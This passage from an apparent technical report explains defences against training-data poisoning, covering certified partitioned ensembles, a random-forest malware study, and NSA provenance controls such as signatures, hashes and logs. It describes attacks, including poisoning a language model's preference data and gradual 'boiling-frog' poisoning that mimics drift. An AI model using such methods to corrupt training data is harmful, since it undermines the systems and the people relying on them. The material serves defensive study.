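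*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows the same difficulty on data about linked items, where labels are scarce. The ensemble's accuracy on clean data fell as the number of parts increased. When the method split up the links, an ensemble with more than about 30 parts did worse than a network that ignored the links. Protecting both labels and links limited the ensemble to about ten parts, which left hardly any useful certificate against even one poisoned label or link.

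### Getting more from fewer parts

The standard certificate assumes that a single poisoned record can change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. If each of the 80 models in the example would change its vote only after three labels in its part were flipped, the attacker would need 90 flips to change 30 votes, and the certificate would rise from 29 to 89.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates how many flipped labels each model in an ensemble can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it certified a ten-part ensemble against up to 26.5% more flips in the median case than the standard method did with 1,000 parts.

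Fewer parts would also help with rare attacks. If a hash spreads 11 Heartbleed flows at random over ten parts, about seven parts will contain at least one. But the method covers only flipped labels and assumes that the attacker can't alter features or add records. The exact calculation also assumes an idealised network of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can use ordinary networks too, but only with looser estimates of how many flips each one withstands.

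An ensemble may help even when the certificate provides no guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model. When the data is split into 20 parts, that much poison would normally reach every model, so no verdict could be certified. Yet the ensemble reduced the attack's success rate to 3% or less in all six cases, and in one of them the rate fell from 35.7% with a single model to 1.5%.

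The best evidence on malware comes from Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*. They trained ensembles of up to 21 random forests on 11,607 Android apps, using counts of short sequences of system calls as features, and flipped labels at random. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped | One forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
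|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| 35% | 76.3% | 84.0% | 96.2% |

Splitting the data among 21 forests lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on clean data but raised it by about 20 points when 35% of the labels were wrong. Changing the features instead of the labels did little harm even to a single forest.

These are measured accuracies, which the certificate does not guarantee. With 35% of the labels flipped, each of the 21 forests received about 190 false labels, but even a unanimous vote is certified against only ten false labels in total. The ensemble probably did well because the random errors differed from forest to forest and mostly cancelled out in the vote. An attacker who flipped the labels of one malware family would cause the same error in many forests.

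Anisetti and colleagues also changed the method to sort records by hash and then deal them out to the forests in turn, so that the training sets are about the same size. Flipping a label doesn't change the assignment, because the hash leaves out the label. But an added record can shift the records after it to different forests, so the usual certificate no longer covers added records. An operator who wants that guarantee should assign records by hash alone and accept training sets of slightly unequal size.

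### Recording where the data came from

An operator can also prevent some poisoning by controlling how data enters the training set and who can change it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on this. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main controls work as follows:

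- Whoever publishes a dataset signs it digitally, and anyone who changes it later signs the new version.
- A log records where the data came from and every later change. People can add entries to this log but can't alter or delete old ones.
- The operator computes a hash of the data after downloading it and compares this with the hash the publisher gave. If they differ, he discards the data.
- The training program checks the stored data before every run. If the check fails, the operator stops the training and audits the whole database.

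Hashes also protect datasets that consist only of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content that the dataset's creators saw there. NSA estimates that gaining enough control to poison one large image collection could cost as little as $60. If the creators published a hash of each item, the replacement won't match it.

Keeping old versions of the training data and model lets an operator undo an attack. If a supplier turns out to be corrupt, the operator can remove its records and retrain, or go back to a version from before the supplier joined. With a partitioned ensemble, only the models trained on those records need retraining. But the operator needs to know which records were bad or when the poisoning began, since any version saved after that point may also be poisoned.

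How much these controls achieve depends on how the poison got in:

| Attack | Effect of signatures, hashes and logs |
|---|---|
| Changing labels or features in stored data, including a replay buffer | The next check exposes the change |
| Publishing a poisoned copy of a public dataset | A comparison exposes it if the original has a signature or hash |
| Supplying poisoned data as an approved source | They don't stop it, but they show which records to remove |
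| Getting antivirus engines to flag harmless apps | They don't stop it, because the files and the engines' votes are authentic |
| Sending misleading traffic to a network that records it | They don't stop it, because the recording is accurate |

The last two attacks are the most realistic for an outsider, and provenance controls help least against them. If an attacker sends chaff across a backbone network, the traffic is real and the sensors measure it correctly. A signature would confirm only that nobody altered the measurements afterwards. Similarly, NSA notes that credentials attached to media files describe a file's origin but can't establish that its content is true.

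The guidance also recommends filtering, ensembles and, when there are few poisoned records, adding clean data to outnumber them. In intrusion detection, adding clean data does little against a rare trigger or a rare attack unless the new data contains the same pattern with the correct label.

NSA also advises that gradual changes in a system's data or performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones an attack. This may be true of most changes, but a boiling-frog attack, which poisons the data gradually, looks like drift. Signed old versions of the training data would let an operator compare this week's traffic with last year's, but the operator would still have to find out why the traffic had changed.
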